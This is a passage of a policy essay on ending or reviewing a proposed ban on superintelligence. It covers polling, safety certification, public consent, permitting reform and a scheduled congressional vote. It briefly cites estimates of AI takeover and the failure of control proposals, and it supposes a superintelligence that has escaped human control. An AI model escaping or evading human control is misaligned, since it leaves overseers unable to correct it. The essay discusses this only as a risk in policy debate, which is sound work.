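Poll results on public buy-in depend heavily on the question. TheZvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, reports that the institute's polling found 64 percent agreement with its position and 5 percent support for the status quo. In the debate, Tegmark said that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure probably includes everyone who did not choose the status quo, even people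 who were unsure. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent think superhuman AI should never be developed.

These numbers have very different consequences for a ban that is supposed to end. If the 30 percent who say "never" are all among the 64 percent, the other 34 percent would accept superintelligence once it was safe, and a scientific consensus might raise acceptance to as much as 70 percent. The second condition would then add almost nothing to the first. But if the pollster asked whether companies should build machines that could do everyone's job, a majority might refuse however safe the machines were. Whoever wrote the question could strongly influence the answer, so a law that relied on polls would have to fix the wording years in advance.

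### A condition nobody can certify

Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and is now a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He told other commentators that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He worried about a ban that would last until somebody proves safety, because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. He argued in the debate that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators check that a plane's turbines and other parts meet technical standards, without asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Ball also thinks that researchers would have to build large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe, and that a ban would reserve that work for one officially approved group. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any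 technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two conditions.

This objection is strong against the Statement's wording and weaker against a numerical limit on risk. Mowshowitz agrees that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, and would ask developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A developer can fail that test and learn by how much. Tegmark said his research group had calculated that the most popular proposal for controlling superintelligence would fail 92 percent of the time, even in their most optimistic scenario. Under a published limit, a developer relying on that method would quickly get a refusal with a reason instead of waiting indefinitely.

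Agreeing on the calculation is harder, because reactor engineers have records of how pumps and valves fail, and no such record exists for superintelligence. "Consensus" is no easier to measure. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone could point to the 62 percent who did not put the chance that high as a clear majority that doubts there is serious danger, or to the 38 percent as proof that no consensus on safety exists.

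Ball's worry about research also applies to a ban with a numerical limit. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith would make it illegal to proceed unless a neutral third party certified that a developer met clear safety standards. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, criticises the most extreme halts because they may prevent the safety research they are supposed to allow time for. Without a permitted route for that research, the evidence needed to lift the ban might never appear. But Carlsmith and Ball both warn that whoever controls that route could gain a lot of power.

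### A ban as the intended result

Many supporters think the procedure should produce an open-ended prohibition. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that governments routinely demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Tegmark argues that learning from accidents was a good way to regulate cars but would be a terrible way to regulate hydrogen bombs or superintelligence. During the prohibition, developers could keep building AI tools that people can control.

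How strong this argument is depends on how likely a disaster is. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if governments do nothing, while Ball put the chance of an AI takeover at around 0.01 percent. Ball later said he made that figure up on the spot, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, which rebroadcast the debate. A break-even calculation cannot settle the disagreement when the estimates are this far apart.

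A ban also deprives people of benefits, and the losses grow the longer it lasts. *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, lists faster medical research and lower prices among the benefits Americans would lose. These losses could be larger than intended because of how superintelligence is defined. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would cover any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which could plausibly include models already on sale.

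Even people who want a long ban have a reason to schedule reviews, because a ban can weaken if nobody updates it. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, but they expect better algorithms to make models below that limit more capable over time. If algorithms made each operation three times as useful every year, then after five years a run at the limit would be equivalent to about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> of today's operations, more than twice the level at which the July FRONTIER Act would start regulating a model. The council would therefore have to keep making decisions to keep the ban as strict as it was originally.

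A delay could end on a set date instead of when a condition is met. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A date lets everyone plan, but reaching 2040 would not show that the technology was safe.

If a legislature heard these arguments and still chose an indefinite ban, that would be a legitimate public decision. It is much harder to defend a ban that continues only because no one has the job of reviewing it.

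### Silence is not a yes

The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, criticizes companies for pursuing a dangerous technology without "broad public consent". When Ball said that Tegmark wanted a group of people to say "Yes" before anyone could build superintelligence, Tegmark replied, "Just like drugs." Approving superintelligence because an authority had missed a deadline would defeat the purpose of requiring a "Yes". The Sanders moratorium is equally strict, since it would not end if Congress did nothing.

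The law sometimes treats silence as agreement, as it did when seed companies did not object when European countries asked to exclude their crops. But those companies had received the requests, understood their own interests and could object by letter. The general public receives no such request, and a missed deadline at a government office reflects the office's workload rather than what people want.

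Consenting to a kind of technology is different from approving each product. If a legislature has already voted to allow a kind of AI system, default approval of a minor update could carry out that decision, as it does for small changes to phone masts, but it could not replace the vote.

The argument also counts against an indefinite ban, because people who have not been asked have not refused either. American developers can train more capable models today without any public vote in favour, but a ban that was never reviewed would also stop them without a recent public vote.

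### Who speaks for the public

Getting the public's explicit consent requires deciding who gives it. In most permit procedures, officials hear from people with the time to attend meetings and the money to sue. Liscow reports evidence that rich people use the environmental review process best. After NEPA passed, richer areas got the more expensive highways, with more features to protect residents. Small, wealthy groups can also use lawsuits to defeat projects that most people want. Liscow thinks adding hearings and court cases does little to make decisions reflect what the public wants.

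Liscow would instead widen participation early and narrow litigation later. Agencies would seek out everyone a project affects, including those who would benefit, during the environmental review or preferably before it. They could hold citizen assemblies, in which a representative group studies the question and advises the government. They could also set a "representation floor", which means first listing the groups that should take part and then reporting at the end whether each did.

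In return, objectors would have less power in court. Under one of Liscow's proposals, if a majority of a state's legislature approved a project, nobody could bring a NEPA suit against it once the agency had finished its environmental document. Suits under other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, could continue.

Liscow suggests that lawmakers might require a majority of each party in the legislature, to protect minorities. That would create a new veto. In a chamber of 100 members split 60 to 40, the smaller party would have to supply at least 21 votes, so 20 of its members could block a project that the other 80 supported. Liscow's proposal also doesn't require the legislature to vote, so a governing party could keep a project it found awkward off the agenda.

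Faster procedures can also favour well-funded applicants. Suppose a developer spends 300 days preparing an application and the public then has 60 days to respond. Cutting the response period to 30 days halves the public's time without reducing the developer's. The developer also employs the people who know the model best, while its opponents may be volunteers reading the documents in their spare time. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by publishing the application well before the response period begins and by paying independent experts to advise objectors.

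Adelman and colleagues, who doubt that lawsuits cause most delays, agree with Liscow about early participation. They argue that it saves time because agencies can deal with objections before people become less willing to compromise. They also cite a study of rules protecting the habitat of endangered species, which found that agencies finished rules with NEPA review an average of 93 days sooner than rules without it. The two groups of rules may have differed in other ways, but the result is a reason not to assume that every extra step slows a decision.

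The weakest part of Liscow's bargain is that the limits on lawsuits would be law, but the early outreach would not be enforceable in court. Liscow fears that if it were, agencies would treat it as another document to defend. But if an agency skipped the outreach, objectors would have less ability to sue and nothing in return. Liscow accepts that with less litigation, a decision's legitimacy depends on how well the early participation works. A legislature could guard against skipped outreach by refusing to vote until the agency had published evidence that each listed group had taken part.

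The result also depends on what question the voters are asked. Ball said he would not support a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote publicly on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not be particularly concerned about the outcome. He expected all nine justices to vote no. But he thought a panel of union representatives and other interested parties could block a model that would do a lot of good if they were asked whether it might lead to job losses.

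Experts are well placed to judge whether an AI system is safe, but that question leaves out most of what the signatories care about. Tegmark said that some feared a threat to national security, others mass unemployment, and religious leaders a loss of human dignity. Whether to accept those changes is a political question even if the system is perfectly safe. This favours letting experts judge the risk and an elected body decide whether the country wants the technology.

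A faster procedure would still express the consent of only one country's public. The essay *The perpetual technological cage* warns that if the United States and China built superintelligence, they might stop every other country from doing the same, by force if necessary. A vote in Congress could not consent on behalf of people in Brazil or Kenya, and the Statement does not specify whose buy-in it means.

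### A vote with a date

A law could turn the Statement's two conditions into a procedure that reaches an answer. The table gives one invented example.

| Part of the procedure | Example of a rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Named deciders | Fifteen independent scientists judge safety, and both houses of Congress then decide whether to allow the technology | Each body waiting for the other |
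| Published test | Twelve of the 15 must find that the risk of losing control is below a limit written in the law | Officials raising the standard as a developer gets close |
| Fixed voting date | The scientists vote every fourth March, and Congress votes within 90 days if they say yes | Party leaders keeping the question off the agenda |
| Result if the vote fails | The ban continues, and an absent member counts as a no | A deadlock, or approval by silence |
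| Waiting period | The question returns after four years | A developer trying again the next month |

Under these rules, the ban might last for decades, but the public would get an explicit answer every four years. If the scientists thought the evidence was too weak, they would vote no and publish what was missing. If they voted yes and Congress refused, people would know that the objection was political and which members had voted to refuse. Congress followed a similar timetable, with no amendments allowed, when it overrode Nevada's objection to Yucca Mountain.

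But Congress cannot completely bind itself. Each house can change its own rules and a later law can cancel the vote, so the date would mainly force members who wanted to avoid the question to do so in public. Appointments would also matter a great deal, because a president who could replace four of the 15 scientists shortly before March might decide the result. Long, staggered terms would make that harder.

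### Coming back until the answer is yes

Applicants can usually reapply after a refusal, but an approval may be permanent. This gives applicants an advantage that grows with every attempt. If Congress voted every year and each vote had an independent 10 percent chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval in 20 years would be 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 percent. With a vote every four years, five in all, the chance would be about 41 percent.

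Real votes are not independent, since most of the same members would be considering much the same evidence. But repeated votes make a refusal harder to sustain in other ways. A developer can pay its lawyers and lobbyists for years, while volunteers get tired and donors move on. The developer can also choose when to seek a vote, for example just after a friendly election or a frightening report about a foreign rival, and opponents have to win every time.

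Safety reviews have a similar problem. If reviewers mistakenly pass an unsafe system 5 percent of the time, a developer that submits it ten times with trivial changes has about a 40 percent chance of getting it through. Tegmark's "Come back when you can" is still sensible advice for a developer that has fixed the fault, but reviewers need to know what the developer changed and consider the earlier failures along with the new results.

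A waiting period has to apply to the question, not only to the applicant. Otherwise five developers could each apply once a year, and Congress would face the same decision about every ten weeks. The law should probably allow an early vote if important new evidence appears, but people will then argue about what counts as new. Letting the scientists settle that would at least keep the decision away from the developer and from politicians who want another vote.

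A waiting period that protected approvals as well as refusals would be dangerous, because a government that discovered a serious fault would have to wait four years to restore the ban. Even without a waiting period, the government might be unable to restore it, because nobody could hold another vote on whether to build a superintelligence that had already escaped human control. Lawmakers could therefore require two votes in favour with a general election between them, as Sweden does for amendments to its constitution.
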